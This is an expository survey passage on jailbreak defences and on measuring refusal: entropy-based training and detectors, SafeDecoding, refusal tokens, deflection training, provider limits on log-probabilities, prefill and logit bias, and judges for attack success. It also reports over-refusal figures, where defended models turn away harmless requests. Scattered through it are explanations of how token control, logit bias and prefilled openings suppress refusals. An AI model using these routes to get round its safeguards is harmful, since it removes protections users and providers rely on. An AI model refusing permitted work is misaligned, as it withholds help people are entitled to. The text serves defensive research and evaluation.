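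The selective condition was supposed to be narrower, yet it did nearly as much harm. This is unsurprising for the questions, since many answers are only a few tokens long and a fifth of the positions may include most of what matters. Captions are a fairer test, and their drop in CIDEr was almost identical (0.885 against 0.892 on Qwen, for example). He and colleagues found that the most probable token changed far more often at high-entropy positions than elsewhere. The words at those positions seem to determine which description the caption gives, and the later words follow from them. The altered image is also an input at every position, including those the method does not target.

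Intervening at only a few positions is therefore not enough to preserve quality. Holding the other positions steady, as the group's 2026 method does, should prevent some of the damage, but a reply can be fluent at all of them and still have the wrong content because of a change at the position where refusal is decided. Evaluators of such methods need to check the content of the answers as well as their fluency.

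### Rewarding low entropy during training

Defenders can use the same signal in reverse. Shen and colleagues built a training method, Safety Instincts Reinforcement Learning (SIRL), that rewards a model for low-entropy replies. It uses 15,000 prompts from a safety dataset and needs no labels. For each prompt the model writes a group of replies, and each reply gets the reward

rᵢ = −H̄(oᵢ | q)

The method then compares each reply with the rest of its group:

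Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Training makes replies with a positive A more likely and those with a negative A less likely. Suppose the cooking assistant answers a request for its withheld recipe four times, with two refusals whose mean entropies are 0.5 and 0.6 and two recipes whose mean entropies are 1.1 and 1.4. The average is 0.9 and the standard deviation is about 0.37, so A is +1.09 and +0.82 for the refusals and −0.54 and −1.36 for the recipes. Training therefore makes the assistant more likely to refuse, even though none of the replies were labelled as refusals. A penalty on KL divergence from the original model limits how much training can change the assistant.

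The next table gives the results for Llama-3.1-8B. The defence rate is the share of jailbreak attempts that fail, averaged over 20 kinds of attack. MATH-500 tests mathematics, HumanEval tests programming, and the AlpacaEval column shows how often a judge preferred the trained model's answers to the original's.

| Training | Defence rate | MATH-500 | HumanEval | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 84.3% | 49.0% | 59.1% | 50.0% |
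| Fine-tuning on example replies | 88.3% | 44.6% | 47.0% | 19.1% |
| Direct preference optimisation | 98.2% | 46.4% | 56.1% | 31.7% |
| Reinforcement learning with a reward model | 87.8% | 49.8% | 59.8% | 52.4% |
| SIRL | 99.1% | 51.2% | 61.0% | 51.9% |
| Random reward | 85.2% | 48.6% | 58.5% | – |
| Reward for high entropy | 72.1% | 45.3% | 54.9% | – |

SIRL matched the best defence rate without the loss of quality that came with preference training. On the other three models, its defence rate was at least 98.7%. The gains in mathematics and programming were small, and the AlpacaEval scores of both Qwen models fell slightly, to 48.5% and 47.7%.

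The last row is the text-only counterpart of the image experiments. Rewarding high entropy made the model refuse less but also perform worse at mathematics and programming. On Qwen2.5-3B, the same reward cut the defence rate from 84.7% to 76.3% and the MATH-500 score from 66.3% to 56.2%. Shen and colleagues say this confirms that high entropy goes with unsafe content. The evidence is weaker than they suggest, because a model trained to be unsure of everything would probably get worse at most things, including refusal.

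The 20 attacks in the table used prompts written in advance. Against three attacks that adapted to the trained model, SIRL still did well on Llama, with a 100% defence rate against two of them. On the Qwen models, one random-search attack lowered the rate to between 71% and 89%. This conflicts with the paper's abstract, which reports rates of at least 89% across static and adaptive attacks.

Rewarding low entropy rewards confidence, even when the response is unhelpful. As training went on, the model became more cautious and sometimes refused harmless mathematics questions. With a weak KL penalty, the defence rate reached 99.7%, but the score on BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, fell by 5.6 points. None of the benchmarks in the main comparison measures over-refusal, so the table may not show all the drawbacks. The researchers suggest stopping training early or keeping a moderate penalty.

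Training the model to minimise perplexity, a related measure of how well it predicts its own text, also works in place of entropy, with defence rates of 98.7% on Llama-3.1-8B and 97.6% on Qwen2.5-3B. Both rewards work only if the original model is already most confident when it refuses. If someone had edited refusal out of the weights first, the same training could plausibly reinforce compliance.

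### Adjusting activations with attention entropy

Dang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TERM*, use entropy to adjust a model while it writes, without any training. Their signal comes from attention, the mechanism by which a model gives weights to earlier tokens when it processes a new one. Attention entropy measures how evenly it spreads those weights:

H = −(1 / ln K) Σᵢ pᵢ ln pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the weight on earlier token i, and K is the number of earlier tokens included. The result is 0 if all the weight is on one token and 1 if it is spread evenly. This differs from next-token entropy, because a model's attention can be spread across the prompt even when nearly all the probability is on one next token.

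TERM first records the attention entropy at one layer while the model reads the prompt. During the reply, it checks whether attention has become more diffuse than that baseline, and turns the difference into a number ηₜ between 0 and 1. It then keeps a running average, so that one odd token has little effect:

Cₜ = ρCₜ₋₁ + (1 − ρ)ηₜ

Finally, it multiplies the layer's contribution at the most recent positions by

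ωₜ = max(−1, 1 − βCₜ)

The setting ρ controls how long earlier values influence the average, and β controls how strongly the average affects the layer. With β = 2, for example, the layer works normally when C is near 0, its contribution is halved at C = 0.25, and its contribution is reversed at half strength at C = 0.75. TERM never specifies a refusal direction. The hope is that disturbing the layer during a suspicious reply lets the model's own safety training take over.

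Dang and colleagues tested TERM against seven kinds of jailbreak and measured over-refusal with two sets of harmless requests that sound sensitive. Their combined score is the defence rate minus the over-refusal rate.

| Model | Defence rate, before → after | Over-refusal, before → after | Score, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 38.1% → 97.0% | 5.6% → 1.4% | 32.5 → 95.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 41.4% → 98.4% | 5.0% → 0.6% | 36.4 → 97.8 |
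| Gemma-2-9B | 30.3% → 89.3% | 13.7% → 6.8% | 16.6 → 82.5 |

Over-refusal fell as defence improved, which is unusual. Ordinary answers seem to have kept their quality as well, since a judge preferred them to the undefended model's between 48.8% and 51.9% of the time. With TERM, Llama generated text at 94% of its normal speed.

Without the baseline, Llama's defence rate was still 93.7%, but the model refused 77.8% of the harmless requests. Without the running average, it refused 83.4%. Raw attention entropy was evidently a poor guide to harm. An evaluator who looked only at the defence rate would have thought all three versions excellent.

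Subtracting the over-refusal rate from the defence rate reveals failures that large, but it can hide smaller ones. On Qwen3-14B, TERM raised the defence rate from 72.7% to 79.1%, and the score improved by 1.9 points even though over-refusal rose from 2.9% to 7.4%. The score gives a one-point change in either rate the same weight, regardless of how many requests of each kind a service receives. If a service received 100 jailbreaks and 1,000 sensitive but harmless requests, TERM would stop about 6 more jailbreaks and turn away about 45 more harmless requests. Both rates also rose on Gemma3-4B, but the gain in defence was much larger (42.7% to 63.3%), while over-refusal rose from 8.7% to 11.7%.

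Dang and colleagues leave adaptive and multi-turn attacks to future work. These attacks matter a great deal for TERM because it acts only when attention becomes more diffuse than it was during the prompt. A long conversation in which attention is already diffuse would raise that baseline, so TERM might detect little further increase.

### Detecting jailbreaks from the first few tokens

A detector only has to flag a suspicious exchange, and another system or a person can decide what to do with it. Rubenbauer, Steindl and colleagues (2026), in *Detection of Adversarial Prompts with Model Predictive Entropy*, use just the first ten tokens of a reply. Their score is

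S = Σᵢ wᵢ (−ln pᵢ)

where pᵢ is the probability that the model gave to the token it produced, and wᵢ is larger for tokens whose removal would change the meaning of the sentence more. Despite the paper's title, −ln pᵢ is the surprise of one token and not the entropy of the distribution. The two usually rise together. For the distributions (0.90, 0.05, 0.05) and (0.40, 0.35, 0.25), the entropies are 0.39 and 1.08 nats, while the surprise of the most probable token is 0.11 and 0.92.

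The researchers compared 50 harmless prompts, 50 plainly harmful ones and 50 jailbreaks on each model. The three score columns in the table below are averages that exclude the highest and lowest quarters of the scores. Precision is the share of flagged replies that followed a successful jailbreak, and recall is the share of successful jailbreaks that the detector flagged.

| Model | Harmless | Plainly harmful | Jailbreak | Precision | Recall |
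|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.44 | 0.72 | 1.00 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.16 | 0.23 | 1.22 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.59 | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| Vicuna-13B | 0.19 | 0.23 | 0.16 | 0.70 | 0.33 |

On the Llama models the detector caught nearly every successful jailbreak. It did badly on Vicuna, which has had little safety training and answered most of the plainly harmful requests anyway. Rubenbauer and colleagues expected this, because they think the signal is a by-product of safety training. Falcon3-7B was also a poor case for the detector because none of the 50 jailbreaks worked on it, which left almost nothing to detect.

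The precision figures depend on a test in which a third of the prompts were jailbreaks. The researchers set the threshold so that a quarter of harmless prompts would exceed it, which lets them calibrate the detector without running any attacks. If 1 prompt in 100 were a successful jailbreak in ordinary use, a detector with 98% recall that flagged 25% of everything else would be right about only 4% of the prompts it flagged. It could trigger a second check that takes more compute, but it would raise too many false alarms to block replies by itself.

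Rubenbauer and colleagues also compared their detector with Llama Guard 3 1B, a model that classifies harmful text. Llama Guard detected only half of the successful jailbreaks on Llama-3-8B, though its precision was higher, at 0.86. Llama Guard was at a disadvantage because its classifications depend on content, and it was given only ten tokens of it.

It is less clear what the score responds to. Mistral answered 62% of the plainly harmful requests, according to a keyword check, but its scores on them were close to its scores on harmless ones. The scores jumped when the researchers added jailbreak wording. The 62% may be too high, because Mistral has no standard refusal phrase and keyword checks work poorly on it. Still, the pattern suggests that strange prompts make the opening of a reply uncertain more than harmful answers do.

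### Detection across layers, and harmless prompts that look harmful

Nikolenko, Papucci and colleagues (2026), in *What Intermediate Layers Know*, measure entropy while a model reads the prompt, before it writes anything. They use the logit lens, which converts an intermediate layer's activations into next-token probabilities as though that layer were the last. This gives an entropy for every token of the prompt at each layer they examine.

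In one comparison, average entropy separated harmless chat from harmful requests with an AUROC of 0.89 on Qwen3-8B, but only 0.67 on Llama-3.1-8B and 0.62 on Gemma-7B. The trend in entropy along the prompt worked better. The researchers measured it by counting how often entropy fell from one token to the next on Llama and Qwen, and how often it rose on Gemma. About two thirds of the way through the layers, this measure had an average AUROC of 0.941 on Llama and Qwen and 0.759 on Gemma. By the final layer, the AUROC on Gemma was 0.567, close to chance.

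These figures came from comparisons with everyday harmless prompts. The researchers then switched to the harmless half of JailbreakBench, whose prompts resemble harmful requests in style and subject.

| Model | AUROC, ordinary harmless prompts | AUROC, harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.941 | 0.348 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.941 | 0.347 |
| Gemma-7B | 0.759 | 0.436 |

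An AUROC below 0.5 means that the score ranked the harmless prompt as more suspicious than the harmful one more than half the time. Reversing the score wouldn't help, because it would then fail on ordinary prompts. Nikolenko and colleagues conclude that the signal reflects how a prompt is put together rather than whether it is harmful. They add that the collapse doesn't imply more false alarms in typical use, where most requests are routine. That is fair for most users of a general assistant, but much less so for a novelist or nurse who often asks about drugs or violence for good reasons.

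The choice of models supports the researchers' conclusion. The Llama and Gemma versions they used are base models without safety training, so the signal in them can't come from learned refusal. The harmful prompts were mostly direct requests with no jailbreak wording, and the researchers did not check whether any model complied. The method therefore detects a style of request, and an evaluator could not use it to tell whether refusal suppression had worked.

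The ten-token detector performed better when the harmless prompts in the test sounded alarming. With 200 such prompts from XSTest, 200 harmful requests and 200 jailbreaks, its F1 score for detecting jailbreaks was 0.81 on Llama-3-8B and 0.82 on Llama-3.1-8B. But the XSTest prompts share only their vocabulary with harmful requests, while the jailbreaks also contained added text such as invented personas and random words. A harder test would add the same kinds of text to harmless requests, for example by asking the cooking assistant for an ordinary soup recipe in a prompt full of stray words. If the detector's score rose as much for that prompt as for a real jailbreak, the detector would be responding to the added text.

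## Judging methods that guide the choice of each token

Token guidance changes a model's token probabilities, while most of the entropy methods only read them. A defensive method from 2024 shows how guidance works.

### Adding back the difference between two models

Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *SafeDecoding*, noticed that when a jailbreak gets a model to open by agreeing, the first words of a refusal are still among its most probable tokens. Their method gives those words a push. They fine-tuned a copy of the model on its own refusals of 36 harmful requests, after GPT-4 had removed any replies that did not refuse. Both models then read the same text, and the software scores each candidate token x:

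P(x) = p(x) + α(p′(x) − p(x))

Here p is the original model's probability, p′ is the copy's, and α is the strength of the guidance. The candidates are tokens that rank near the top for both models, and the software rescales their scores to add up to 1.

Suppose a user tries a jailbreak to get the cooking assistant's withheld recipe, and the reply can only start with "Sorry" or "Here". The original model gives "Sorry" a probability of 0.30, and the safety-tuned copy gives it 0.80. At a strength of 0.5, the new probability is 0.30 + 0.5 × (0.80 − 0.30) = 0.55. The probability of "Here" drops from 0.70 to 0.45, so greedy decoding now starts the reply with "Sorry".

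A strength of 1 would reproduce the copy's probabilities, but Xu and colleagues used 3, which triples the difference between the copy and the original. In the example the scores become 1.80 and −0.80, which are not probabilities, but greedy decoding needs only their order. A strength of 3 also magnifies any over-caution in the copy. If the original gives "Sorry" a probability of 0.02 on a harmless request and the copy gives it 0.20, either model alone would answer, but the guided score is 0.02 + 3 × 0.18 = 0.56 and the assistant refuses. Xu and colleagues guide only the first two tokens, partly to avoid overly conservative replies, but that wouldn't help here because the first token already commits the assistant to refusing.

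Averaged over six kinds of jailbreak, attack success fell from 83% to 4% on Vicuna-7B and from 10% to 1% on Llama-2-7B. The models did only slightly worse on ordinary tasks. On MT-Bench, a test of instruction-following scored out of 10, Vicuna went from 6.70 to 6.63 and Llama-2 from 6.38 to 6.07. Generation took 7% longer on Vicuna and 3% longer on Llama-2. Neither of the paper's two tests of helpfulness focuses on harmless requests that sound alarming, so they could easily miss over-refusal of the kind in the example.

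The attack success rates are also less certain than they look, because they came from matching refusal phrases. Xu and colleagues call it rare for the guided model to refuse and then comply, but it did so in 31 of 250 replies (12%), and phrase matching would count all 31 as refusals. They also had GPT-4 rate harm, and its average rating on Vicuna fell from 4.3 to 1.2 out of 5, so the problem was probably small on that model. The guided model can comply after refusing because the original model writes everything after the second token. SafeHold, the 2026 fine-tuning defence that trains on every word of a refusal, targets the same failure.

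### What token control does to the text

Attackers have used similar control over token choice to weaken refusal, but there is little evidence about the quality of the resulting text. *Strategic Deflection* (Rachidy, Hmamouche and colleagues, 2025) tested one such attack on three small models and found success rates of 89% to 95%. Its judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, labelled each reply safe or unsafe and did not score accuracy or coherence. The sample replies from Llama-2 have misspelt words, missing letters and words run together. The success rate for that model was 93%, but that figure does not show how many of the replies were useful.

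One likely cause of the damage is that a single token can be part of many words. Suppose a recipe service bans the token "nut" to keep nuts out of its recipes. If the model builds "doughnut" and "nutmeg" from that token, it has to misspell them or use other words, but it can still recommend almonds.

### Setting the refusal rate after training

SafeDecoding needs a second model running beside the first. Jain, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal Tokens*, instead used a single model, Llama-3 8B, which they fine-tuned on replies that began with one of two special tokens, one for refusals and one for answers. The developer chooses a threshold T, and the reply must start with the refusal token whenever that token's probability is above T. If the cooking assistant gives the refusal token a probability of 0.3, it will answer when T is 0.5 and refuse when T is 0.1. The developer can change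 T without retraining the model.

Jain and colleagues tested the model on 1,000 requests it should decline and 379 similar ones it should answer. The 1,000 included requests that were unsafe, treated the model as a person, left out necessary information, had no settled answer or asked for something the model could not do. The next table shows the share of each type that the model wrongly answered, followed by the share of the 379 acceptable requests that it wrongly refused. All five versions of the model were trained on some acceptable borderline requests.

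| Version | Unsafe | Treats model as a person | Incomplete | No settled answer | Beyond its abilities | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No special tokens | 0.8% | 16.0% | 13.4% | 19.6% | 12.3% | 18.2% |
| One refusal token, no threshold | 0.5% | 12.2% | 9.3% | 14.2% | 9.6% | 13.3% |
| One refusal token, T = 0.1 | 0.0% | 6.2% | 5.0% | 11.5% | 5.2% | 22.8% |
| A token for each type, no threshold | 0.8% | 14.8% | 11.2% | 14.4% | 14.6% | 11.6% |
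| A token for each type, T = 0.1 for two types | 1.3% | 9.9% | 9.9% | 6.4% | 10.8% | 11.9% |

With one refusal token, setting T to 0.1 reduced missed refusals of every type but raised over-refusal from 13.3% to 22.8%. For unsafe requests alone, that is a poor trade, because the model would refuse 5 more per 1,000 unsafe requests and 95 more per 1,000 acceptable ones. Most of the reduction in missed refusals came from the other types of request.

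Separate tokens for each type of request let a developer make the model quicker to refuse only those types it most often fails to refuse. In the last row, Jain and colleagues lowered the threshold for requests that treat the model as a person and for those with no settled answer. Missed refusals fell sharply for both types, while over-refusal rose by only 0.3 points. The researchers chose these thresholds using the test requests, so the gain may be smaller on new requests.

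The borderline examples in the training data affected over-refusal more than the refusal tokens did. Without those examples, over-refusal was about 32% with or without a refusal token. Average scores on general benchmarks hardly changed in any version.

The special token usually matches the reply that follows. After the refusal token, the judge labelled 29 of 1,048 replies (3%) as answers. Many of these disclaimed having opinions or feelings and then answered the question. After the answer token, the judge labelled 46 of 323 replies (14%) as refusals. Counting tokens would therefore give a slightly wrong refusal rate, and the error would be worse among replies marked as answers.

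The table covers only plain requests, so it provides no evidence about jailbreaks. Jain and colleagues warn that a user who could insert the answer token might bypass the decision, and they advise providers not to give API users access to that token. A more recent method, the written assessment in *ShallowDefend*, also makes the decision before the reply begins.

### Answering with something harmless

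Refusal tokens work only while the developer controls which tokens the model can produce. Rachidy and colleagues designed a defence for when an attacker has that control. Training the model to refuse later in a reply won't help much if the attacker can suppress refusals throughout, so the researchers trained it to deflect, which means appearing to comply while giving related but harmless information.

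They had GPT-4o rewrite each of 100 harmful instructions as a harmless question on the same topic. They combined each instruction with 34 openings that agree to the request, making 3,400 training examples, each with a preferred reply and a rejected one. In the cake example, both replies would start "Here is the recipe", but the preferred reply would go on to describe the cake's history, while the rejected one would give the recipe.

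The training method, contrastive preference optimisation (CPO), minimises

L = −ln σ(β ln p(y⁺ | q) − β ln p(y⁻ | q)) − λ ln p(y⁺ | q)

where q is the request, y⁺ is the preferred reply and y⁻ is the rejected one. The function σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β and λ are settings. The part before the λ term gets smaller as the deflection becomes more likely than the harmful answer. Because the two replies share an opening, the opening's probability cancels out of that comparison, and the model has to learn from what comes next. The λ term makes the deflection itself more likely, which helps to keep the text fluent.

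The following table shows results on 520 harmful requests. The harm columns give the share of replies that the judge labelled unsafe, and the last column gives the share of replies to plain requests that contained refusal phrases.

| Model | Harm under attack, before → after | Harm on plain requests, before → after | Refusal phrases on plain requests, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 92.6% → 34.9% | 0.0% → 1.5% | 99.6% → 98.0% |
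| Llama-3.2-3B | 89.3% → 8.5% | 6.2% → 0.0% | 95.8% → 85.6% |
| Mistral-7B | 94.7% → 13.1% | 36.2% → 0.4% | 93.3% → 92.1% |

On Llama-2, the 2024 method of training models to refuse after a harmful opening reduced harm under attack only to 59.4%. This supports the argument that an attacker who controls the tokens can suppress late refusals too. The training method also mattered a great deal. With the same examples, ordinary DPO left harm on Llama-3.2 at 72.6%. This may be because DPO has no λ term, but DPO also differs from CPO in using a reference model.

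Deflection makes any test that counts every non-refusal as a successful attack misleading. After training, 14.4% of Llama-3.2's replies to plain requests contained no refusal phrase, and the judge found no harmful replies. Attack success on such a test would rise from 4.2% to 14.4%, even though the share of harmful replies fell from 6.2% to zero. The error would probably be much larger under attack, because the model is supposed to reply without refusing.

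Counting refusal phrases can also make a model look safer than it is. Before training, 93.3% of Mistral's replies to plain requests contained a refusal phrase, yet the judge labelled 36.2% of its replies unsafe. At least 29% of the replies must therefore have contained a refusal phrase and been labelled unsafe.

The model seems to have kept its general abilities. Scores on a test of general knowledge fell by 1 or 2 points, truthfulness scores rose by 2 to 6, and mathematics scores barely changed. Each test had only 100 questions, too few to detect a small loss. None of them measured how often the model deflects legitimate questions, which could be a more serious problem than over-refusal. A user who asks for a cake recipe and gets the cake's history may not realise that the assistant withheld anything, and so may not know to look elsewhere, as they would after a refusal.

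The defence also faced only one token-level attack, which resembled the training data. Someone with the weights could try to train the deflection away.

### What a provider can safely expose

Companies that run models on their own servers can restrict token-level access, though each restriction also takes useful information from legitimate users. *Unlock Gemini’s reasoning* (Dong, 2025) announced in July 2025 that developers could see the probabilities of Gemini's chosen tokens and the top alternatives. Google suggested using them for classification with confidence scores, for autocomplete and for evaluating answers based on retrieved documents. An attacker can also use them to see when a change to the prompt made refusal less likely, even if the model still refused.

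Google has since withdrawn this access from newer models. In *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, J_Kvt asked on Google's developer forum why Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.6 Flash returned no probabilities when Gemini 2.5 Flash did. According to the reply, Google intentionally stopped returning them for 3.X models. In *Using GPT-6*, OpenAI tells developers to remove the temperature setting and any requests for token probabilities unless they have turned reasoning off. Developers can turn it off in GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but not in GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol. In *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, a developer who had moved from GPT-4o to GPT-5 mini asked how else to score confidence.

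Token biasing gives users more power because it changes the output. OpenAI's *Create chat completion* defines the bias as a number from −100 to 100 that the software adds to a token's logit before sampling. A bias of 1 raises a probability of 10% to about 23%, while a bias near 100 forces the token and one near −100 bans it. Developers can use biasing to restrict a classifier to a few labels or to avoid an unwanted word. Users can also directly change how likely the words of a refusal are. OpenAI still documents the setting but warns that support varies by model. A copy of Microsoft's documentation lists it as unsupported on reasoning models.

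A provider can support fixed labels without letting developers bias tokens by having them specify the reply's format, as OpenAI does with Structured Outputs. This gives developers narrower control, but a format can still leave the model no way to refuse. The multiple-choice instruction suppressed refusal in Llama, which is a reason to test these features too.

Writing the opening of a model's reply has similar uses. Anthropic once recommended it for skipping preambles and keeping a character consistent in role-play, but it is also a direct way to bypass shallow safety training. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide*, both models now return an error if a developer tries to do this, and developers should put instructions in the system prompt instead. The models also reject requests that force them to call a tool, which would also determine how a reply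 begins.

Anthropic also restricts sampling. For the earlier Claude Fable 5, AWS's *Claude Fable 5* specifies that temperature must be 1.0 or unset. Users therefore can't flatten the distribution, but they can still repeat a question many times and wait for an unusual reply.

Safety may not be the main reason for all these limits. OpenAI ties its limits to reasoning, and token probabilities reveal less about refusal when a model writes a chain of thought first. The restrictions still prevent the simplest forms of token-level refusal suppression on these services.

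Providers can also add safeguards that don't depend on the model's own refusal, so lowering the probability of refusal words would not switch them off. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, in its guidance on GPT-5.6, describes classifiers that check for cyber and biology misuse as the model generates output. The classifiers sometimes pause a reply for several seconds and occasionally block legitimate work.

These safeguards change how an evaluator should count refusals. Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5* explains that when a safety classifier declines a request, the service reports the refusal in a separate status field and names the policy area. A script that searches only for refusal phrases could record the resulting empty reply as a non-refusal. Developers can also have the service retry a declined request on another model, and an evaluator might then score that model's answer by mistake.

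Without token probabilities, outside evaluators have to estimate refusal rates from repeated replies, which takes many more samples. If a model refuses a request 99% of the time, an evaluator who samples ten replies has about a 90% chance of seeing only refusals.

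## Measuring whether refusal has gone

Attack success rate is the share of harmful requests that count as answered under a stated test. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, could not always reproduce published success rates, partly because studies define success differently. Some count any reply that does not explicitly refuse, some require a real attempt at an answer, and others require a reply that provides what the user requested. If the cooking assistant responds to a request for its withheld recipe by listing two ingredients and stopping, the reply is a success when anything short of an explicit refusal counts, but a failure when the reply must contain a usable recipe.

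### Prompts and baseline

The mix of topics affects the measured refusal rate because models refuse some kinds of request far more often than others. *SORRY-Bench* (Xie, Qi and colleagues, 2024) found that ten earlier test sets covered self-harm only about a third as often as fraud, and its own set has ten requests on each of 44 topics. Wording also affects the rate, and rewriting the requests in technical language raised the share answered by 8 to 19 percentage points on all eight models tested. A formatting mistake can look like a successful attack, because Llama-2 and Gemma answered 7 to 30 percentage points more of the requests when the researchers left out the chat markers that normally surround a user's message.

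Those models are now old, but the topic of a request still matters for newer ones. Maple and colleagues tested eight models, including DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6, which gave unsafe replies to 1.6% of plain requests about violent crime and 20.3% of plain requests for sexual content.

An evaluator therefore needs to measure a baseline by sending the same requests to the unmodified model, with the same settings and no jailbreak. If the cooking assistant already reveals its recipe 20% of the time, a jailbreak with a 25% success rate has added only 5 percentage points.

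### How much of the reply to read

Keyword matching searches a reply for stock refusal phrases and counts the reply as a success if it finds none. It takes very little compute and always gives the same result for the same reply, so researchers still use it on large collections. *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (2026) uses it as the main measure for about 215,000 replies, with a language-model judge as a second measure.

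Evaluators often search only the first part of each reply for a refusal, and Zhou and colleagues showed that both short and long limits cause errors. A search of the first 32 tokens misses a refusal that comes later, so the evaluator records a success. A search of 512 tokens can count a full answer as a refusal, for example when the cooking assistant gives the whole recipe and then adds "I cannot recommend eating the raw batter".

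Other errors are unrelated to length. A reply that agrees to the request but provides no content counts as a success. A complete recipe for an "I'm sorry" cake counts as a refusal if "I'm sorry" is on the list, because the reply repeats the cake's name.

Replacing the keyword list with a better judge fixes many of these errors, but only if the model can finish its replies. If the software cuts every reply off at 100 tokens, no judge can determine whether a recipe would have followed.

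### How many replies to sample

Sampling more replies per request finds more of the answers a model gives only occasionally, but it also gives the judge more chances to make a mistake. Studies commonly count a request as answered if the judge flags any of the sampled replies. Suppose the cooking assistant never reveals its recipe and the judge wrongly flags 1% of its replies. With one reply per request, the measured success rate would be about 1%. With 100 replies, it would be 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%, if the errors were independent.

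*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) shows that this happens in practice. The researchers had people label more than 6,000 replies that a judge had flagged as harmful, then multiplied each attack's success rate by the judge's precision, the share of flagged replies that really were harmful. After this correction, an attack that makes thousands of attempts per request went from the highest success rate to the lowest in one comparison.

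That correction is rough, because it removes false alarms but can't add back the successes that the judge missed, since nobody labelled the unflagged replies. It can also discount a request too much when several replies are flagged. If 30% of flagged replies are real successes, one flagged reply gives a 30% chance that the model answered, but five give 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%, if the errors are independent. They probably aren't, since a judge that misclassifies one reply to a request is likely to misclassify similar ones. Still, the paper's advice to collect several flagged replies per request is sound. Reporting the share of individual replies that succeed also helps, because sampling more replies does not in itself raise that figure.

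### A worked example with 100 replies

Suppose an evaluator collects 100 replies to requests for the cooking assistant's withheld recipes. A person reads them all and finds a recipe in 30, but keyword matching counts 38 as successes.

| | Keywords: answered | Keywords: refused | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person: answered | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| Person: not answered | 18 | 52 | 70 |
| Total | 38 | 62 | 100 |

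Keyword matching got 28 replies wrong, but the two success rates differ by only 8 points because its 18 false successes and 10 missed answers partly cancel out. Two methods can therefore give similar success rates and still disagree about a large share of the replies.

Cohen's kappa measures agreement on individual replies, after allowing for the agreement that would occur by chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

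pₒ is the share of replies on which the two methods agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree if each kept its own success rate but assigned its labels at random. In the example, pₒ is 0.72 and pₑ is 0.30 × 0.38 + 0.70 × 0.62, or 0.548. Kappa is therefore 0.172 / 0.452, or about 0.38. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

*Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (Young, 2026) studies models whose weights have been edited to remove refusal. It cites kappas for agreement with human labels of 0.37 for keyword matching, 0.61 for the trained classifier WildGuard and about 0.81 for fine-tuned language-model judges. All three come from *SORRY-Bench*, for which six people labelled 7,040 replies. When the six labelled the same 100 replies, the average kappa between pairs of people was 0.905, which is a realistic ceiling for any judge.

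Xie and colleagues also reported how often each judge recognised answers and refusals. The next table shows the results of applying those rates to the 100 replies in the example. The last column gives the kappa from the full test.

| Judge | Counted as answered | Correct | False successes | Missed answers | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword matching | 38 | 20 | 18 | 10 | 0.37 |
| HarmBench classifier | 17 | 15 | 2 | 15 | 0.53 |
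| WildGuard | 47 | 29 | 18 | 1 | 0.61 |
| GPT-4o with a prompt | 26 | 24 | 2 | 6 | 0.79 |
| Mistral-7B, fine-tuned as a judge | 34 | 28 | 6 | 2 | 0.81 |

The true success rate is 30%, but an evaluator could report from 17% to 47%, depending on the judge. Kappa alone doesn't show whether a judge overcounts or undercounts successes. HarmBench and WildGuard have fairly similar kappas, but HarmBench misses half of the answers, while WildGuard finds nearly all of them but also reports many false successes.

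An inaccurate judge also makes improvements look smaller. If a defence cut the true rate from 30% to 5%, keyword matching with the same error rates would show a fall from 38% to 28%.

The 0.81 figure probably makes the fine-tuned judges look better than they are. Xie and colleagues trained them on human labels for other replies to the same 440 requests, so their training, unlike that of WildGuard and HarmBench, included examples of what counted as an answer to each request.

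### Choosing a judge

Trained classifiers are fast and repeatable, but each applies the definition of harm it learned in training. A classifier built for a different purpose can be useless. In *SORRY-Bench*, a tool that detects toxic language agreed with human labels barely more often than chance (kappa 0.01), because a polite reply can contain harmful instructions.

A language-model judge is easier to adapt because evaluators can rewrite its prompt, but it may itself refuse. When Xie and colleagues asked Llama-3-8B to reason before judging, it often declined to give a verdict, and its kappa fell to −0.51. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) avoided this problem by using a model without safety restrictions.

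Mu compared six judges on two sets of human-labelled replies, running all but the HarmBench classifier on the same underlying model. The best was JADES, which breaks a request into smaller questions and scores how well the reply answers each one. Its accuracy was 92.3% on a set that included refusals and 95.2% on one that did not. StrongREJECT came second, with 89.5% and 93.0%. The judge that gave a single overall verdict and the one that checked three broad criteria did worse. More structured judging seems to help, although the JADES team also created the set that included refusals.

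Accuracy can be misleading when successes are rare. In the set without refusals, people labelled only 73 of 330 replies as successes, so a judge that always answered "failed" would have been right 78% of the time. JailbreakBench's judge scored 85.5%, but based on its other scores, it flagged about 85 replies as successes, of which 30 were failures, and missed 18 successes.

*Did the LLM Answer the Question?* (2026) compares a new judge with a simply prompted language model on a set of replies, 21% of which were successes. With Qwen as the underlying model, their average errors were close, at 0.15 and 0.19. But across underlying models, the new judge's F1 score ranged from 0.61 to 0.69, while the simple judge's ranged from 0.07 to 0.58. A judge that rarely reports a success makes few errors on such a set, but it also finds few of the successes. StrongREJECT had the highest average error of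 the three, 0.38, despite doing well in Mu's tests, so a judge's ranking may not carry over to a different test.

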